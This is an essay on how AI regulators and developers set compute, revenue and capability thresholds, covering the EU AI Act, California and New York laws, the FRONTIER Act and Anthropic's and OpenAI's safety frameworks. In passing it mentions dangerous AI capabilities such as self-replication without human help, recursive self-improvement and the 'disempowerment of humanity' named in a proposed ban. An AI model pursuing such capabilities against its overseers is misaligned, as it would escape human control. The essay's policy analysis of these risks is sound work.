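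The drafters of the American Constitution had read about Greece and Rome, where some officials were chosen by lot, so at least some of them must have known of the practice. Vermeule suggests that they disliked it because they thought good government should rest on reason. He borrows the explanation from Jon Elster, who argued in 1989 that people avoid lotteries even when there are strong arguments for them, because they would rather go through the motions of reasoning than admit that reason cannot settle a question.

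The loss of information does not explain this reluctance well. Judges under McGinnis's proposal would know everything about a case except who would decide it, and jurors hear the evidence after the draw. Some lotteries do have other drawbacks. A representative who might face voters in Ohio or Oregon at the next election has little reason to learn what either state needs, and the voters who know her work could not reward her for it.

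People seem to accept lotteries more readily for choosing decision-makers than for giving out something valuable. In the 1980s the American government awarded licences for mobile phone networks by lottery. This stopped officials from favouring their friends, but it attracted hundreds of thousands of applications, many from people with no plan to build a network. Some winners sold their licences for large profits, and in 1997 Congress replaced most such lotteries with auctions.

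## Thresholds for AI models in legislation

Legislators who want extra safety checks on the most powerful AI models have to define a class that will include future models, because developers replace their models within months and a list of names would soon be out of date. Most have defined the class by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

An AI language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it predicts the next piece of a text, and the developer's computers adjust each parameter slightly to improve the prediction. Every piece of text, or token, takes about six operations per parameter: two for the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Training compute is therefore roughly

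6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1, for example, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 followed by 24 zeros.

More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so a high compute threshold exempts small companies and university laboratories without anyone having to test their models. Developers also know early how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve the chips months ahead. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the EU's AI Act relies on this. According to the Act's recitals, training takes so much planning that a developer should know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold.

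This helps regulators but is a problem for the veil argument. If developers can tell that they will cross a threshold, they know their stake in where it is set and can lobby the people who set it.

### Where the lines are

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model that used more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a class of models with systemic risk. Its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold to the class. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that the model doesn't belong there, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

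These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could fine companies for breaking them from a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This exemption helps a leading developer less than it seems to, because a replacement model has to comply from the start. If a company replaces its main model after eight months, it gets only eight months of relief out of the two years.

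California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and other changes to the model, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that any developer over the threshold must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer that also passes a second threshold, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more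 than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers must provide the report only when they release a new model or substantially change an old one, so models already in use were exempt. The risk plan requirement has no such exemption.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois law also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

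In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

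| Rule | Compute line | Further line for the heaviest duties | Duties begin | Who can move the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked) | 10²⁶ | None | January 2024 | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | None | August 2025 | European Commission |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10²⁶, plus $100 million in training costs | None | Never | A state agency |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | State legislature |
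| RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue | January 2027 | State legislature |

### Who was already over the line

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Google probably used more for Gemini Ultra, released in December. By these estimates, at least two companies had already exceeded the threshold of 10²⁵ operations when EU negotiators agreed on it that month. The European Commission acknowledged in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that "a handful of companies" made models in the systemic-risk class. By February 2025, six months before the duties took effect, several leading systems had crossed the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's figures.

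No publicly known model had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order, or when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The first to do so was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI estimated that it used several times 10²⁶ operations. That summer, supporters of California's SB 53 described the companies it would cover as existing firms that "have trained a model" of that size and were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it, according to an argument for the bill in a California Legislature analysis.

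The executive order and SB 1047 are therefore the better tests of a threshold set before the models it will govern exist. But even when no developer has crossed a threshold yet, rule-makers may still be able to predict which ones will.

### How long a developer takes to cross

Suppose a developer's largest model has used *C* operations, the line is at *L*, and the developer multiplies its compute by *g* every year. It will reach the line after

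12 × log(*L*/*C*) / log(*g*) months.

A developer whose training compute starts at 10²⁵ operations and grows fourfold a year reaches 10²⁶ in about 20 months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the developer would take about 17 months. The table gives the time to reach 10²⁶ at three rates of growth.

| Largest model so far | Twofold a year | Fourfold a year | Fivefold a year |
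|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 21 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 10²⁵ | 40 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| 10²⁴ | 80 months | 40 months | 34 months |
| 10²³ | 120 months | 60 months | 51 months |

Growth since 2023 fits the faster rates. If Grok 3 used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the compute used for the largest known model grew nearly twentyfold in the 23 months after GPT-4 came out, or four to five times a year. Somebody who applied the formula to GPT-4 in October 2023 would have expected the first models above 10²⁶ in 2024, slightly earlier than they appeared.

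A wrong estimate of how fast training compute grows changes when a leading developer crosses the threshold, but hardly affects whether it does. Even if its compute only doubles each year, a company at 10²⁵ operations crosses within three and a half years. It could stay below the threshold only by ceasing to compete with the other leading developers, which none of them planned to do, so these companies were unsure only how soon the rule would start to hurt them.

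A university laboratory that trains models with 10²³ operations knows just as well where it stands relative to the threshold. If its compute grew at the fastest rate, it would cross the threshold in a little over four years, but it would need a thousand times as much compute and cannot raise the money.

Developers far below a line may even profit from it, since it burdens their larger rivals. Suppose that being over the line costs a developer 4, and staying under it while competitors cross is worth 1. A developer that crosses with probability *p* expects

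(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p*,

which is above zero only if *p* is less than 0.2. A leader that is certain to cross expects −4, and a laboratory that is certain not to expects 1. They disagree about the rule, like two parties that already know who has won an election. Only a developer whose chance of crossing is somewhere near one in five has trouble telling which side it should be on.

### Legislators are not developers

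Legislators vote on compute thresholds, but their stake in them is less direct than a developer's. A legislator may have taken donations from technology companies, may represent the city where they pay taxes, or may fear being blamed if a model helps somebody make a weapon.

Many legislators probably have very little stake. A member from a farming district who votes on SB 53 has no AI company to protect and does not expect to get one. If she votes impartially, she does so because she is disinterested, like Robespierre's colleagues, and not because she is uncertain about whom the bill will affect. By contrast, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both Californian bills, represented San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and he could see that his bills would burden both companies.

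Legislators are often uncertain about the technology itself. A member may not know whether a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will cover three companies or thirty. Developers know, or can guess much better, and they will tell her whatever helps their case. Knowing less than the developers gives her no reason to be fair, and it makes her more dependent on lobbyists than she would be if she understood the numbers.

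### The French government and Mistral

In the EU talks of late 2023, some of the rule-makers had a domestic company to protect. The European Parliament wanted duties for every developer of a foundation model, a general model on which other companies build products. By October, negotiators were moving towards a compromise that reserved the strictest duties for the most powerful models. In November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

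France had Mistral, a Paris start-up then a few months old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs and one of Mistral's advisers and early shareholders, campaigned publicly against the stricter proposals. The negotiators agreed on binding duties in December anyway, but set the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, more than Mistral had used to train any model it had released.

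On that day's figures France stood to gain from the deal, because the duties would fall on American companies and spare its own. President Emmanuel Macron nevertheless criticized it within days, warning that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented. The arithmetic above suggests a possible reason. A French official who thought Mistral had a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold would expect to gain from it, while one who put the chance at 60 per cent would expect a loss of 2. French officials had good reason to think the chance was high. By Epoch AI's estimate, Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which put it over the threshold.

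In December 2023, nobody could be certain that a company with a few dozen employees would keep up with Google. This uncertainty is about as close as a compute threshold has come to putting a legislator's own interests in doubt, but it did not make the French government noticeably more impartial. The government judged that the company, which it favoured, would probably cross the threshold, and argued for the weaker rule.

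### Moving the lines in California and New York

American developers focused on who would face the heavier duties. SB 1047 began with a compute threshold, and Wiener added the $100 million cost threshold in 2024 after start-ups and investors complained. Another amendment protected companies that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill.

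SB 53 followed the same pattern. Amendments raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. The higher threshold gives a company with $100 million in revenue that triples its sales every year about 18 more months without the heavier duties. It makes no difference to OpenAI or Google, whose revenues were already far above both figures.

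In New York, the lobbying changed what the threshold measured as well as its level. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It exempted accredited colleges and covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

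The switch from a spending test to a revenue test particularly helps start-ups that have raised a lot of money but have no product to sell. One with $2 billion from investors would have been a large developer under the spending test but is a small one under the revenue test. Everyone negotiating in the winter of 2025 could have worked out which companies were in that position. Choosing between the two tests when the accounts are known is much like choosing a population bracket when the census is known.

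Some companies backed rules that were certain to cover them. Musk supported SB 1047 in August 2024, while xAI was assembling the computers that trained Grok 3, and Anthropic supported SB 53. They may have thought the risks were serious. Complying would also have cost them little, and the rules would have bound their competitors. Neither explanation depends on uncertainty about who would have to comply.

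### What nobody could have known

The best argument that these thresholds do keep rule-makers uncertain about whom a rule will affect comes from developers outside the leading group. xAI was founded in 2023 and had only recently been announced when Biden signed his order that October, yet it was among the first companies to exceed 10²⁶ operations. An official who set the threshold in 2023 knew that OpenAI and Google would cross it, but could hardly have foreseen that xAI would too.

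Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, are also hard to predict because a few of them can afford to increase their training compute suddenly. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ operations. If Meta's compute had then grown fivefold a year, it would have reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in early 2025. Instead, Meta increased its compute about 45-fold in a year, and by July 2024 Llama 3.1 had used nearly four times the threshold. In December 2023, a European legislator who cared about open models might not have known whether the threshold would soon burden them. The act's lighter treatment of open-source developers does not extend to models with systemic risk.

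Efficiency, by contrast, keeps capable models below the threshold. DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold, yet V3 competed with models well above it. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that OpenAI's GPT-5 also probably took less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into improving the model after the first stage of training, which uses the most compute. LexisNexis lists efficiency, distillation and these later stages of training as reasons why compute may be a poor guide to danger.

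If anyone can build a dangerous model with a third of the compute, a legislator cannot be sure which companies a fixed compute threshold will cover in five years. She may also be unsure whether it will cover the right ones, but that concerns the quality of the rule more than her own interests. Uncertainty about which companies it will cover would restrain her self-interest only if she cared about a company in the middle of the field, as the French government did. A Californian legislator with donors at the largest companies knew quite well what those companies would have to do.

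Legislators are less certain which developers a compute threshold will cover in later years, which ought to discourage them from writing rules that favour particular companies. A developer that trains models with 10²⁴ operations today will use more than 10²⁶ in about three years if it keeps up with the leaders, so a legislator who writes harsh duties for today's largest developers may find that they also apply to a company she wants to protect. But she will worry about this only if she expects the threshold to stay where it is.

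### Raising the line as compute grows

Article 51 gives the Commission the job of amending the thresholds, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. It can do so by an order that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. In California, an early version of SB 53 let the attorney general change who was covered. Opponents got that power removed, and the state's Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommendations every year from January 2027. New York's Department of Financial Services can make detailed rules under the RAISE Act, but the statute itself sets the thresholds.

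Someone has to be able to move a compute threshold, because a figure that marked the largest models in 2023 will soon describe fairly ordinary ones. But whoever moves it can see which companies are about to cross it. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and the threshold rises by a factor of *r*, the ratio between the threshold and the developer's compute shrinks by a factor of *g*/*r* a year. With fivefold growth, a developer at 10²⁵ reaches a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ in 17 months. If the threshold starts at 10²⁶ and doubles every year, the developer needs 30 months. If it also rises fivefold a year, the developer never reaches it.

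A federal bill would allow this adjustment only upward. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues in July 2026, keeps the 10²⁶ compute threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says that a Commerce Department official could "increase, by rule" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The summary mentions no power to lower them. Developers already over a threshold would have a reason to lobby the official to raise it, while people who want wider coverage would have to go back to Congress.

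The bill also sets its upper thresholds differently from the states. It would classify a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would be very large, and would have to pay a licensed outside body to assess its safety continuously. A company with $600 million in revenue and $700 million in AI spending therefore counts as large in California but would not under the federal bill. A company with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would be large under the federal bill but is not in California. Each company can tell from the two definitions which government it would prefer to be regulated by.

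### Postponements and federal override

The thresholds have so far been easier to abandon than to change. Biden's executive order lasted fifteen months. It was better timed than most of these rules because he signed it before any known model had reached the threshold. He needed nobody else's consent, which helped him act early but also let his successor cancel the order on his first day in office.

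The EU has delayed other parts of the AI Act. Detailed duties for companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU has since postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It did not postpone the duties for models above the 10²⁵ threshold. Those had begun three months before the proposal, so postponing them would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following.

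In the United States, companies and officials who dislike state thresholds have asked the federal government to override them. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but that December Trump signed one telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

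Obernolte and Trahan published a narrower draft in June 2026 that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed a month later, would bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk reporting, audits and incidents. Its summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026.

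A federal override would reopen the state laws at the request of people who know how those laws burden them. It could still be strict with developers. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that SB 53 does not provide. An override would mainly take away a state legislature's ability to rely on its own threshold staying in force. A Californian legislator who expects Congress to replace SB 53 within two years has little reason to think about whom it will cover in ten years.

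### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a different kind of threshold in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the corporate death penalty.

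Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence could apply to existing models as well as future ones, because it also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that existing models already have some of these traits. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models could do both. The bill would forbid possessing such a system as well as building one, so a developer could break the law by keeping a model it finished before the law passed.

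Reason, a libertarian magazine, treats this as a drafting fault. The sponsors might reply that a pause is meant to stop today's leading developers. Both can be right, and either way, legislators would know whom the bill would hurt when they voted on it. The bill is about as specific as a list of the largest AI companies, and its sponsors have said openly that these companies worry them. A member of Congress with friends at one of the companies would know which vote would help them.

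In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. News that month showed how hard it would be to find a threshold that no company had reached. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Reason notes that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Congress could settle the argument by setting a threshold that no company has reported reaching, such as a fivefold speed-up, but companies that had already doubled their pace would still know they were on course to reach it.

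## Thresholds AI developers set for themselves

In September 2023, a month before President Biden signed his order, the AI developer Anthropic published thresholds for its own models. They were based on what a model could do rather than how much compute was used to train it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a study of the policy by the research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

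Such a promise is an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain precautions in place, and must delay the model until they are. His main example of what he calls a tripwire capability is the ability to coach someone with no relevant expertise through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer could release a model with this capability only if determined users reliably failed to get that help from it, and could keep it at all only if terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

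The ideal test for this capability would give novices the model and see how many produced and released a weapon, but nobody could run it. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but it may not be close even if it does well. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the precautions start when tests show that the capability is near. Developers have mostly decided for their own models how near it must be.

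At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish thresholds for severe risks. According to the UK government, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later compared twelve companies' policies. Eight of the companies stated conditions for halting development, and all twelve explained how they would update their policies.

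### Promising before the capability exists

Karnofsky argues that an if-then commitment can appeal both to people who expect a dangerous capability soon and to people who think it is decades away, if it comes at all. The first group expects the commitment to produce real precautions, while the second expects it to require little more than some testing, so they can sign the same document without settling who is right. A developer that commits early also knows what security it will need and roughly when, so it can hire people in time.

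A threshold that a developer sets for itself resembles a veil rule, because the developer commits to it before knowing how things will turn out. But the developer knows whom the threshold will bind. It does not know when a model will meet the trigger, whether a rival will get there first, or how much the precautions will cost. Uncertainty about the cost has no veil effect, because the developer still knows that it will have to pay. Uncertainty about who will reach the trigger first is more promising, because the developer could be either the company that has to pause or the one that catches up in the meantime.

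Suppose two developers are considering a joint rule that whichever reaches the trigger first must pause for safety work. The pause would cost the leader 10 and be worth 6 to the follower, and each would also gain 4 because a disaster became less likely. A developer with probability *p* of arriving first expects

−10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) + 4 = 10 − 16*p*,

which is above zero if *p* is less than 0.625. The two will therefore agree if each has between a 37.5 and a 62.5 per cent chance of being first. At even odds, each expects to gain 2. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it expects to lose 6 and refuses.

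The veil works here only because the rule binds both developers. A developer that makes the promise alone pauses when it is first and gains nothing when it is second, so its expected payoff is −6*p*, a loss at any odds. It might still promise in order to please its staff, customers or regulators, or because it cares about the public, but uncertainty about the race gives it no reason to. The Seoul commitments came closer to a joint rule, although a company could not count on its rivals to stop at the same point, because each would set its own thresholds.

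People who know exactly whom a promise would bind can still agree to it if they disagree about whether its trigger will ever be met. An executive might think there is a 2 per cent chance that her company's models will ever meet a trigger, and that the precautions would then cost the company 100. She expects to lose 2, so she signs if signing brings the company 5 in goodwill. A colleague who puts the chance at 80 per cent signs too, because he thinks the precautions will prevent something worse. Both are content with the promise because each thinks the other's estimate is wrong, as with Fagan's temperature-triggered carbon tax.

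This does not make the terms impartial. If the cost of the precautions doubled to 200, the sceptical executive would expect to lose 4 instead of 2 and would still sign, so she has little reason to read the terms closely. They may be far too strict, or too vague to require anything. An impartial person would weigh the cost to the company against the danger to everybody else, but the executive has not done so because she expects neither to arise.

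Suppose the head of an AI company signs a promise that earns the company goodwill worth 5 immediately but will lose it 100 if a model meets the trigger. Once new evidence raises her estimate of that chance above 5 per cent, she would no longer accept the same deal. If abandoning the promise would lose the company 30 in trust, she will want to abandon it as soon as she thinks the trigger has more than a 30 per cent chance of being met, which may be years before it happens. When the trigger is certain to be met, abandoning the promise saves the company 70. If companies behave this way, they will start rewriting their promises as they approach a threshold, much as legislators have postponed delayed laws before they took effect.

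A company might also rewrite a promise because it has learned something. The first if-then policies appeared only in late 2023, and Karnofsky warned that many of their tests and precautions could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thought regulators would eventually have to impose stricter rules than developers would set for themselves.

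### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which includes a dated list of the changes. Under the first version, a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that the capability, at the level it first had in mind, did not need the stricter safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. These reasons are plausible, and both changes made the policy easier to comply with.

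The timing of a change Anthropic made in May 2025 looks worse. Its ASL-3 security standard was for models that might help people build chemical or biological weapons. On 14 May it decided that the standard need not protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may well be right, but Anthropic made the change when it knew which model would have to meet the standard and had a good idea of what compliance would involve. It did put the rest of the precautions in place, even though it could have argued that the evidence was unclear.

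Until 2026, the core of Anthropic's policy was a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped this promise when it completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, about which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while careless ones continued, it says, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy.

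Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Where competitors stand | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
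| All those that have or will soon have one can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| At least one that has or will soon have one cannot make a strong safety case | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

In the two-developer example, Anthropic has dropped the promise that leaves a developer worse off whatever the odds, and has offered to follow a joint rule if others do. This is reasonable for a company that fears being the only one to stop. But it leaves Anthropic with no firm duty to delay in the bottom-row situation, which the company considers likely enough to prepare for. The duty in the top row is also limited, because it lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic is five months ahead and the safety work takes eight, the duty will end before the work is finished.

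Anthropic also tries to control its own bias with conflict-of-interest rules rather than veil rules. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models are risky too, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Outside reviewers of these reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

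### A threshold that Anthropic declared met

The threshold for automating AI research has been the hardest to define. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly the reason that progress has doubled in speed and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain.

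Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and revised its definition in April and July 2026. The July revision excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic excluded them because the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, an idea it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize".

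This revision took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of 15 July and put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the company's private data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. In Anthropic's ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. When a measurement is this close to the threshold, small choices about the definition determine whether it counts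 as crossed, and by July anyone making those choices could see roughly where the company stood.

Anthropic then acted faster than a company trying to avoid the threshold would have. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold on its own. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations, which Zinner says matters because the research behind faster models is already done by the time tests show that progress has sped up. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models confidential.

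There are less flattering explanations for the early announcement. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and companies that hide important facts from investors can face lawsuits. Crossing the threshold also required less of Anthropic than it once would have. The company now plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, search them for threats using AI, fund ambitious security research, and test its models' behaviour systematically and publish what it finds. None of these plans requires it to stop, though they could be expensive.

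Stopping would have cost far more by then than in 2023. Mowshowitz interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. It had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that by late November Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing former allies in the AI safety movement. Keeping a promise to pause at this threshold, made when the company was young, would by then have meant suspending its main plan for making money.

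Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic talks about slowing the leading developers down but will not do most of it alone. Anthropic answers that the slowdown has to be collective. In June 2026 it urged the whole industry to get ready to slow down together, with Anthropic taking part, in case AI starts to develop the next generation of AI (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation and listed steps the company was taking voluntarily. A joint rule would remove the main objection to pausing alone, but it is harder to agree on now than in 2023 because the developers have a much better idea of who is ahead and who would have to stop first.

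### OpenAI's revisions and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. OpenAI replaced these rules in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three main categories, the first covering biological and chemical weapons.

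OpenAI's revised framework no longer included persuasion among its main categories. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the old critical level had described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. If OpenAI had thought such a model impossible, it could have kept the category and expected almost no restriction from it. Dropping it would make more sense if OpenAI thought the category might one day restrict it, but OpenAI may instead have wanted to concentrate on harms that a developer's safeguards can prevent.

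AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

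Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that early promises could include similar "escape clauses" for when a developer outside the system was close to building more capable models. OpenAI's version does not require the rival to be ahead. It also lets OpenAI judge whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, when OpenAI may have a product of its own waiting for release. If several developers adopt such clauses, one careless company can loosen the duties of all of them.

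AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework but credits OpenAI with giving it a more sensible structure and covering the risk that a model might misbehave while the company is using it internally. It objects that OpenAI did not say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company with such a vague framework has less need for an escape clause, because it can comply by setting itself a low standard of proof.

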